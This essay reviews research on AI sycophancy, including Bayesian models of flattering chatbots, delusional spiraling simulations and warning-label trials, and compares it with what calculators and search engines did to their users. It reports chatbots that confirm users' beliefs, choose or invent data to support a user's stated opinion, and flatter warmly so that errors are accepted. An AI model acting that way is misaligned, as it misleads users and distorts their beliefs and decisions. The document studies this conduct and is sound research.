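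An answer is informative only to the extent that it depends on the truth rather than on the asker's view. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits this into two requirements for a language model. Pressure independence requires that a user's insistence not change the probabilities of the model's answers. Evidence responsiveness requires that those probabilities change when the evidence supplied points the other way. The second requirement is needed because a model that gave everyone the same verdict, whatever the evidence, would meet the first but be useless.

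A user's statements are often evidence too, as when she says she was in hospital on the day in question. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy about facts as moving further towards the user's belief than the evidence justifies. It also reports that sycophancy and legitimate updating use partly overlapping model components, so a developer who suppresses sycophancy may also weaken legitimate updating.

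A calculator meets the condition almost perfectly, since its user's hopes cannot affect the result. A search engine does much worse when given a slanted query, which people often write. Searching for "Reasons to skip a sibling's wedding" will bring up sympathetic pages whether or not she was right, so finding them should barely change her mind, though an argument on one of them might if she had not thought of it. She can also see the slant, since she typed the query, and can search again in other words.

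If the assistant knows her history, rewording her question may not be enough, because the model can also infer her view from the stored profile. Three new chats would share that profile, so they would be even less independent than they look.

Most of these differences are of degree. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far a model's expressed support for a factual claim shifts with the user's apparent belief, excluding prompts that supplied new evidence. On their scale, 0 means no shift and 20 means the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance. When users discussed the claim in conversation, scores for current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When users set a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70. A candid assistant can therefore be more informative than a slanted search,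 though it can be less candid about a claim that a request assumes.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) see a "qualitatively different dynamic" in assistants, because a search engine selects from existing pages while a language model generates text on demand. Bayes' rule alone does not support that distinction. If a user would have received a supportive paragraph whether she was right or wrong, it gives her no evidence, and it does not matter whether a stranger wrote it years ago or a model wrote it just now. A better candidate for a difference in kind is that she can read her own query but cannot see how a profile or the model's training affected the reply. This contrast is incomplete, though, because search engines also use some data about the user.

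### Growing certain without learning anything

In Batista and Griffiths's model, a chatbot flatters a user by choosing examples that fit her explanation of the evidence. The user starts with some evidence $d_0$ and holds beliefs $p(h \mid d_0)$ about the possible explanations $h$. She tells the chatbot one explanation, $h^*$, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore $h^*$ and draw its next example from the real process. Over many rounds, her beliefs would then approach the truth if it was among the explanations she considered. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example $d_1$ from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution of examples one would expect if $h^*$ were true. She assumes that $d_1$ came from the real process and updates her beliefs correctly on that assumption.

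Averaged over everything she might say and receive, her belief does not move:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The reason is that the chatbot's examples, averaged over what she might say, have exactly the distribution she already expected. But individual users' beliefs do change. Imagine a hundred women in the same situation, each 60% sure she was right. After many rounds, about sixty would be almost certain they were right and about forty almost certain they were wrong. The average would still be 60%, and the numbers would be the same whatever the truth was.

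In the model, the chatbot confirms the forty women in their self-blame. The social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues described would instead reassure them, which would raise the average. The model fits a chatbot that echoes whatever hypothesis it hears, so it suits questions of fact better than quarrels.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot set to confirm might offer 8-10-12, and one set to disconfirm might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the true rule. But someone who thought the examples were chosen at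 random would reasonably take 8-10-12 as support for her guess, because a broad rule like "even numbers" would rarely produce such a neat run by chance.

Of the participants who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those given disconfirming sequences, 8.4% of those given confirming ones, and 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose sequences. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. Most participants who received random sequences learned that their guess was wrong but did not find the right answer.

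The confidence results are clearer than some of the discovery results. Chance could explain the gap in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences. More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with under 2% in the confirming one. With a fifth chatbot, told to praise participants but not how to choose sequences, 11.8% found the rule. That was about twice the ordinary chatbot's share, so praise probably wasn't what kept people from finding it. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. The cause would then be a misunderstanding of the task rather than a habit of pleasing users learned from raters. Participants also got every example from the chatbot, whereas people in Wason's original version proposed their own sequences, though they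 too mostly chose ones that fitted their guess.

### An ideal reasoner who trusts the wrong source

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. A user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question of fact. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, choosing each answer with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of data, each of which points to the true answer with probability 3/5, and reports one piece of data to her. With probability $\pi$, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, inventing data if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted those in which she became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

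Their first user naively assumes that every report is impartial. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so her confidence passes 99% once one side has twelve more reports than the other. When the chatbot always flatters, half of the conversations end with the user nearly certain of the falsehood, because the truth no longer affects the reports and early opinions decide the direction. Forbidding the chatbot to invent reports lowers this rate. But even a chatbot that flatters in only one round in ten, and only by choosing between true reports, produces significantly more false certainty than an impartial one.

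The second user knows exactly how a flattering chatbot picks its reports but not how often it flatters. She starts by treating every rate as equally probable and estimates the true one from the replies. She was misled much less often than the first user, but at flattery rates from 0.1 to 0.5 she was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upwards her risk declined, because constant agreement showed her that the chatbot was flattering. A chatbot restricted to true reports misled her more than one that could invent them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

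The increases for this informed user have to be small. If she starts at 50% and her picture of her source is correct, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in only about one case in a hundred, because the claims she is 99% sure of must be true about 99% of the time. For a user who is right about everything except the flattery rate, the same limit applies to the average over all rates. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters among a billion users. Still, the naive user updates her beliefs correctly, so the jump from about 1% to 50% comes from her false belief about her source.

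Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model and found a similar contrast, about 45% for naive users at a high rate of flattery and almost none for informed ones. He then let each user talk to a friend who treated the user as an honest informant. The informed user passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as the naive one. But he measured distortion as the distance between what the friend believed and what the friend would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who has learned nothing therefore also adds to the measured distortion, because she has nothing true to pass on.

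In both simulations, the chatbot is the user's only source of information until the conversation ends. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which analyzed over 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional conversations, found evidence consistent with users and chatbots reinforcing each other's false beliefs. But the strongest influence it estimated was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which Chandra and colleagues' model omits.

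### Whether people discount flattery

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That does not follow for the naive user, because a stubborn person who ignores most advice is harder to sway with flattery, even though she learns less from a good adviser. The models are built on an assumption about how much users discount agreement, so they cannot be used to find out how much real users do.

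People do make allowances for an adviser's motives. According to a summary of earlier research in *Under the Influence* (2026), a Bayesian model that includes those motives best describes people's judgements, but people can miss how a speaker exploits the inferences they are likely to draw.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would make people discount flattery. Their 2,610 participants discussed real conflicts with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no banner, but their belief that they had been in the right was only 0.08 standard deviations lower. Chance could explain that difference, though the interval,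 from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03, leaves a small benefit possible. The banner also did not reliably increase their willingness to repair the relationship. In the Bayesian models, people who trust a source less learn less from it, but here trust fell without a detectable change in what people concluded. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly by making people feel understood, which the banner did not change.

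People also depart from Bayes' rule without flattery. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI system's opinion. When that opinion was "over 21", participants who already put the chance above about 62% hardly changed their estimates on average. When the system contradicted participants, the confident ones changed their estimates most. Telling participants how accurate the system was made little difference. If the same held for advice, the woman at 60% would gain little confidence from repeated agreement and would never reach 97%. But participants saw only a label under a photograph, with no reasons or sympathy, and fewer than half of them individually showed this cut-off.

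An experiment using conversations also had mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four. Those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the ordinary one, which fits the idea that disagreement carries more information than agreement. But with about fifty people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

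## What calculators and search engines did to their users

Researchers have tested two assumptions about the history of calculators and search engines, and each is only partly right. People who see AI assistants as one more tool assume that the fears about these older tools came to little. Those who think assistants differ in kind assume that the older tools never adapted to their users or pleased them.

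### Calculators in the classroom

Cheap pocket calculators reached schools in the 1970s, and parents and teachers soon asked whether children who used them would still learn basic arithmetic. In the United States, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) recommended calculators for schools, but the dispute lasted decades. According to an essay NCTM published, when American pupils did poorly in an international comparison in the 1990s, many people blamed a "dumbing down" of the curriculum and often saw calculators as the main culprit. Some people, including some in California, wanted to ban them from elementary schools.

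In a typical study, some classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons while similar classes did not, and both then took the same test. Students could use calculators on some tests, but not on those meant to check for lost skills.

Marilyn Suydam reviewed the early studies and counted their results. The calculator group did better in 43 comparisons, the other group did better in five, and the rest showed no clear difference. But a count gives a small difference in one class as much weight as a large difference across several schools. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, Hembree and Dessart (1986) therefore carried out a meta-analysis of 79 research reports, converting each study's result to a common scale and averaging them. In every grade but one, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at pencil-and-paper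 work, both in exercises and in solving problems. Calculator users also liked mathematics more and had more confidence in it.

The exception was Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. With twelve grades studied, one exception could be chance, but a real effect would not be surprising because children of that age are still practising written multiplication and division.

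*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies using the same general method, and Ellington published a version with 54 studies in 2003. Pupils who had learned with calculators did better when they could use them in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered their skills.

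This is good evidence against the fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic in schools. It is weaker evidence about adults. Teachers in these studies went on teaching written methods, and few researchers follow a class for more than about a year. An accountant who has used a calculator for thirty years may well have become slower at long division, and a school experiment would not detect it. Adults who take family quarrels to an AI assistant also have no teacher giving them regular practice in judging other quarrels unaided, so the reassuring classroom result may not carry over to advice.

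### Remembering less because a computer remembers

The best-known worry about search engines concerns memory. In *Google effects on memory* (2011), the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments. In one, people answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to identify the colour of words shown in red or blue while remembering a six-digit number. A word that is already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour and slow their response. Computer-related words such as "Google" slowed people more than other words did, especially after hard questions. The researchers took this to mean that not knowing an answer had made people think of computers.

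In the other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer and remembered fewer of them if they expected the computer to keep them. They were also better at remembering where a statement was saved than what it said. Wegner had earlier described how couples and colleagues divide up the work of remembering, so that each knows whom to ask. He and his co-authors suggested that people had come to rely on the internet in the same way.

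The British Psychological Society cautioned in a commentary that the experiments had not involved the internet, and that people might have forgotten the statements just as readily after writing them in a notebook or telling them to a friend. If so, the effect comes from trusting any reliable store of information, and search engines only made such a store larger and quicker to consult.

The colour experiment did not replicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large on average, and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them. From the Google paper they repeated only the colour experiment, first with 104 people and then with a total of 234. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public record of replications, gives p-values of 0.26 for the first group and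 0.45 for everyone together, so chance could easily explain the small difference they found.

Sparrow objected that the replicators had changed the design. They had asked people to memorise one number per block of words instead of a new number for each word, and they had shown the words more than once. She had run the original in 2006 with a word list that included Altavista and Netscape, and she thought its computer terms had since become obsolete. The replicators had asked her team for materials and received none.

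*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* describes another attempt, in Berlin, that addressed these objections. Its 117 participants memorised a new number for each word, saw no word twice, and read newer terms such as "WhatsApp". After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer terms and 825 to respond to other words. The results were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. The team had departed from its plan by excluding participants over 44, but the ratio rose to nine when everyone was included.

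Neither replication tested memory, and the original finding about memory has held up better. Later experiments also found that people remembered deleted information better than saved information, but the difference disappeared if saving had failed in a practice round. In other experiments, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second better. People seem to stop memorising information when they have reason to trust that it is saved, and they can use the freed effort for something else.

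Actually searching for information can also reduce how much people learn. *Information without knowledge* (2021) compared people who looked up facts online with people who read the same information on a screen, as described in KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence that the internet is making us dumber*. The readers learned more, even though the searchers had found the right material.

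Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and called the average effect moderate. That average is hard to interpret because the individual results ranged from 0.85 standard deviations in one direction to 4.38 in the other, and a difference of 4.38 would leave almost no overlap between two groups. The studies they classified also included one on taking reading tests on screen or on paper and another on memory training by smartphone, neither of which is mainly about looking things up. Surveys are also inconclusive. *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* (2024) found that people who used the internet more often had better memory for events, but people with good memories may find the internet easier to use.

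### Mistaking access for knowledge

In Gong and Yang's analysis, studies of people's confidence in their own memory and intelligence showed an average effect of 0.91 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.59. The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Searching for explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015). Some participants looked up explanations online, for example of how a zip works, while others could not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things on unrelated topics, and the searchers rated themselves higher.

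Nine experiments ruled out the simpler causes of the effect. Searchers still rated themselves higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, and they did so even when their searches found no answer. Searchers also tended to choose a more active brain as their own when shown pictures of brains with different levels of activity.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the finding in four experiments. In the last, some people did not search but saw a list of results with short previews before reading the explanations, and they became as confident as people who had searched. Seeing some of the content in advance may have made the explanations feel familiar, and people may have mistaken that familiarity for knowledge.

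A search engine can therefore raise people's opinion of themselves without praising them, so growing more confident without learning anything is not a harm unique to assistants. Overrating your understanding of zips is a different mistake from overrating your conduct towards your brother, and it is easier to expose because a listener can simply ask you to explain how a zip works. But if people grow more confident after using an assistant, flattery may not be the cause, since an ordinary search might have had the same effect.

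### How far search results follow the user

Search engines adapt to their users less than many people believe. In an early audit, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013) had 200 people run the same queries on Google from their own accounts and compared the results with those of fresh accounts. About 12% of results differed because of personalisation, after allowing for random variation. The researchers then used artificial accounts to find the cause. Logging in and location measurably affected the results, but search history did not. Google has changed a great deal since 2013, so the figure does not describe today's search engine.

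In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) studied volunteers during the American elections of 2018 and 2020, using browser software that recorded both the results Google showed them and the pages they opened. In both years, the news they opened came more often from sources that matched their politics, and more often from unreliable sources, than the news Google showed them, so most of the slant in what they read came from their own choices.

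Users' approval can still affect a search engine's results. Testimony in the American government's antitrust case against Google revealed in 2023 that its ranking also learns from which results people click. Like a rater's choice between two answers, a click records what someone preferred, not whether it was true. But the search engine can use clicks only to reorder existing pages, and clicks from many users affect everyone's results.

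The volunteers' results also depended on what they had typed, so comparing results with clicks misses any slant already in the query.

### Slanted questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, on how people's beliefs slant their search queries. Leung and Urminsky first asked people what they believed about a topic, such as the health effects of caffeine, and what they would type into Google to learn more. People who thought better of caffeine tended to write more favourable queries. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24 across six topics, and most queries leaned neither way. When people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of these people said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was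 probably unintentional.

The researchers randomly assigned people slanted queries. Some searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Their opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the query, and the same happened on all six topics. The search results caused this difference, rather than the queries themselves. When the researchers gave people different queries about caffeine but showed everyone the same balanced results, opinions did not differ.

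The effect also influenced a small real decision in a study where Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

A separate study replaced the Google results with answers from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to the same slanted queries. The answers did mention the other side. An answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, also warned that too much could cause insomnia. Opinions still moved with the query. For three of the topics, the gap between people who saw answers to opposite queries, in standard deviations, was:

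| Topic | Google results | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

Neither tool was consistently worse. Leung and Urminsky tested them in separate studies, so the table is only a rough comparison, and a single answer from a 2023 model cannot show the effects of a long conversation with a current assistant. Later experiments compare assistants and web search more directly. Leung and Urminsky's results do show that a tool can give slanted answers without flattery. A tool designed only to return relevant answers will often confirm the assumption behind a question. Participants in the ChatGPT study did not tell the system about themselves, argue with it or receive compliments.

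In one study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a search, using either their own words or the balanced query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, people whose beliefs differed by one point before the search differed by 0.64 points afterwards, on average. Among those who used the balanced query, the difference was 0.55 points. Both groups mostly kept their earlier opinions, and the wording of their queries explained only a small part of why.

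Searching again did little good. People whom the researchers prompted to do a second search ended with opinions tied to their starting ones at least as closely as people who searched once. With only 130 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Thinking about the opposite query worked better. When people considered, before searching, how their beliefs might have differed if they had used that query, the gap between those who looked up benefits and those who looked up risks shrank by about half, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

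This weakens one contrast between search engines and assistants. A second web page found with a similar query may well agree with the first, so a user who doubts the first page needs to ask a different question, as she would with an assistant. The woman who missed her brother's wedding could ask either tool why missing a sibling's wedding hurts people, though an assistant's stored profile of her could affect its answer.

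Changing the tool worked better than relying on its users. Leung and Urminsky built a search page that secretly mixed results for the user's query with results for a balanced one, and this changed what people believed about caffeine. They then built two chatbots on ChatGPT and asked 793 people to use one of them to find out how age affects thinking. Both answered in about 250 words, but one gave the most relevant and accurate answer it could, while the other gave a balanced view with pros and cons. People who used the balanced chatbot ended with a more favourable view of ageing minds, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40 for the other group. The balanced answers affected people's beliefs, but did not necessarily make them more accurate.

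People found the balanced answers just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattering advice. The topics may explain the difference. Few people are hurt to learn that coffee has risks, but a balanced answer about the wedding would include the possibility that the woman had treated her brother badly. A developer could probably broaden factual answers without annoying many users, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether the same is true of personal advice.

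Microsoft's AI-powered Bing was already broadening some queries, though not reliably. For example, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. But with a question about caffeine, the researchers still found the usual effect of a slanted query.

### Flattery from a plain computer

None of these experiments involved praise. Fogg and Nass (1997) tested praise by itself in *Silicon Sycophants*. In a guessing game, 41 participants suggested questions to help a computer tell animals apart, and the computer commented on their suggestions. One group believed its praise reflected the quality of their work, another knew the praise was unrelated to their suggestions, and a third received neutral comments.

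The people who knew the praise was empty still felt better than those who got neutral comments. They also thought they had done better, enjoyed the exchange more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere. The computer had no memory of them from earlier sessions and little resembling a personality, so flattery alone seems to have produced the effect.

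The experiment had only 41 people in three groups, so its estimate of the effect's size is rough. But its result fits the much larger trial of warning labels by Ibrahim and colleagues. In both, knowing about the flattery did not cancel its effect.

Some users had confided in ELIZA three decades earlier, although it mostly rephrased their statements as questions and gave almost no opinions. People have therefore long been susceptible to a machine's attention and praise.

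Computer flattery is now easier to get and can be more specific. In the guessing game, the experimenters wrote stock comments in advance that would have suited any suggestion, and few ordinary programs of the time complimented anyone. A conversational assistant can praise a woman's particular reasons for missing a wedding whenever she asks, and preference training may make such praise more common. However, Fogg and Nass measured feelings after one short session. They did not test whether flattered people returned to the computer more often, took its advice on anything that mattered, or turned to it instead of their friends.

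## Experiments that set assistants against web search

A fair comparison of assistants with search engines gives people the same task and randomly assigns each person a tool. If people could choose, those who picked ChatGPT might differ from those who picked Google in patience or in how much they already knew. Several teams have run such experiments, and most found some difference. But apart from flattery, memory and persona, an assistant also gives a finished answer instead of a list of links, and that alone could change what people learn and believe.

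### Learning from a summary

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments, online and in a laboratory, with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model's summaries or ordinary web search, then wrote advice on it. In the first experiment, 1,104 participants learned about planting a vegetable garden, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. People who used the summaries developed shallower knowledge. They also cared less about what they had learned, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

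The researchers also had 1,501 other people rate the advice without knowing where it came from. These readers found the advice people had written after using a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025).

Melumad and Yun predicted a gap even when both groups got the same core facts, so their explanation does not depend on the model being wrong or leaving anything out. Someone who searches has to choose a query, decide which pages to open, notice where they disagree and put the pieces together. With a summary, that work is already done. Yun told NMSU, the university where he teaches marketing, that this convenience often means less depth. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on language models in higher education, describes a similar result from another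 team. People who researched a topic with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but they engaged with the material in less depth.

*Information without knowledge* found earlier that people learned more from reading facts than from searching for them, which seems to conflict with this result. Both results may hold if searching distracts people from individual facts but gives them practice in selecting and combining facts, which writing advice requires. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the better tool depends on what the person needs to do afterwards.

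The readers' ratings are also an indirect measure, because nobody tested whether the search users' advice would have grown more vegetables. PsyPost points out that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and that people with a personal stake in a topic might behave differently. For example, a woman deciding whether to apologise to her brother might read a summary more carefully than someone paid to learn about gardening, or she might stop reading at the first sentence that clears her of blame.

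Even taken at face value, this is evidence about cognitive offloading. The participants left the selecting and comparing to the assistant, and their own understanding suffered. Flattery, memory and persona play no part in the explanation. A good encyclopaedia article also selects and compares for its reader, so on this account it should carry some of the same risk. Search engines that print an AI-written answer above their links should carry more. The relevant difference would then be between summaries and sources, and assistants and search engines can both provide either.

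One possible remedy is to add sources to the summary. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, describes a condition in which the assistant supplied live web links. Such links can restore the work of searching only if people open them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked the pages that people visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot had instructions to link to its sources every time, but those links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened.

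### Faster choices and unnoticed errors

Of the studies here, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of a ready-made answer. The researchers asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and to make five choices, each between two cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer. Some participants used a search engine that returned links from Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

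The researchers left out conversation so that any effect would more likely come from the form of the answers. They instructed the model to act as a search engine for facts about vehicles and to refuse any query that referred to an earlier one. They also fixed its settings so that the same query always produced the same response. In these respects the tool resembled a calculator. It could not remember the user from one query to the next, it had almost no persona, and it answered questions about facts such as cargo space, on which users had no opinions to flatter.

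For the last choice, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong. The model often gave the cargo space of the 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats down, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
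| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Chance could explain the small difference on the first four choices, but not the large one on the last. Of the 51 people using the language model, 30 asked it one question about the final pair. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a correct answer and chose correctly. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), also reports that nobody questioned the suspiciously small figure for such a large car. Afterwards, people rated the language model's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

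This is overreliance, and it occurred without flattery, memory or much of a persona. The participants also liked the language model much better than the search engine. If people return to an assistant more readily than to a search engine, convenience may be enough to explain it.

How much such errors matter depends on how often they occur. If the language model's three-point advantage on the first four choices were real, it would still be the less accurate tool overall if more than about one choice in sixteen were as hard for it as the last. The model dates from 2023, and current assistants make fewer mistakes of this kind. Yazan and colleagues searched a public collection for questions that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so the team had to write five of its six questions itself. But rarer errors could also give people less reason to check.

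A second experiment tested a remedy with another 120 people, who used a language model for three choices. The model again tended to err on the last. One group saw its answers as plain text. For the other two groups, the tool coloured a figure red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one of these groups also saw more probable figures in green. On the last choice, 26% of people with plain text were correct, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours helped mainly because they prompted people to ask again.

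The researchers had made asking again more useful than it would usually be. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so a follow-up question would normally produce the right figure. They also arranged for the mistaken figures to be low-confidence ones, but real models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. Still, unlike Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banner, which hardly changed what people concluded, a red figure showed people which part of the answer to check, and they could check it by asking for the cargo space again. Colour could not help in this way with a statement such as "you had every right to stay away", because there is no measurement to look up.

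### Where other comparisons agree and differ

Yazan and colleagues' review of earlier comparisons suggests that, on average, people do about equally well with an assistant or web search. In one experiment, people had to find the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites but did no worse. In another, people carried out 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing Search. They performed about equally well with both, but felt more successful and put in less effort with Bing Chat.

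The disadvantages appeared when the assistant was wrong. People who used ChatGPT's explanations to check factual claims were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but incorrect explanations misled them. In a study of medical questions, people with access to an AI system checked fewer facts and gave less accurate answers than people without it. Those who also searched the web agreed with the system less blindly, but this did not fully make up the difference.

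In one set of results in the review, people found the same sort of information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation. If that holds generally, dialogue adds some risk that a finished answer doesn't, even without flattery.

These comparisons used factual and practical questions, so researchers could mark the answers and count errors easily. But such questions leave little room for the flattery that concerns critics of AI advice. Few people hope for a particular answer about cargo space, whereas the woman might hope for one about her brother's wedding.

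### A warm chatbot with a search button

Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment that separates persona from the content of an answer. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A button below each answer opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other source.

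About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers with emojis and emotional language. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The opening compliment meant that the experiment varied flattery slightly as well as tone, but the compliment was about the question and did not depend on what the user believed.

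When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a very small increase to a fourfold one. When the chatbot was right, the estimated increase was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the estimate for all answers together. The evidence therefore does not show that warmth makes people especially prone to accept errors. It may make them slightly more likely to agree in general, which helps when the chatbot is right.

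Warmth did not detectably change how often people chose the correct answer. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still pick another wrong one, and greater agreement with the mistake need not lower accuracy by much. The chatbots also differed only modestly in how warm they seemed. On a seven-point scale, people rated the warm one 5.66 and the supposedly neutral one 4.78, which is still fairly warm.

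The search button did not end overreliance. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer of these sites, but warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked. The researchers measured trust after the task, so it may partly reflect how the task went.

People who opened more ordinary web pages didn't get more answers right either. This may not count against the advice to check an assistant against the web, because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so people who searched were likely to find the same mistake. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but when the chatbot's answer was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A second assistant may mostly have reassured people who already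 had the right answer. Participants chose what to consult, so these associations don't show how checking would affect someone who normally doesn't check.

Every participant in this experiment had both a chatbot and web search. People also mix the two in ordinary life, and *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studies this habit through people's browsing. But no group had only a search engine, so the experiment cannot show how the effect of warmth compares with the effect of receiving an answer at all.

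### Separating ready-made answers from flattery

A ready-made answer saves people the work of finding and weighing sources, while a flattering one favours the view they already hold. If people tend to accept ready-made answers, the woman who missed the wedding and her brother should move closer to agreement when they both read the same verdict on their quarrel, but further apart when each of them consults a flattering assistant.

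Slanted queries can also drive people apart, as Leung and Urminsky found, so an experiment would have to control what goes into each tool as well as what comes out. The following design would do this. Participants describe a real quarrel, say how sure they are that they were in the right, and have a short conversation with an assistant about their lives. A week later they return, and the researchers turn each account into a neutrally worded question. Chance then decides which of six forms of help each person receives:

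| Group | What people receive | Compare with | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | A list of pages about similar quarrels | | |
| Plain page | A candid verdict based on those pages | Links | The ready-made answer |
| Neutral chat | The same verdict, in a conversation | Plain page | Conversation |
| Warm chat | The same verdict, in a warm tone | Neutral chat | Persona |
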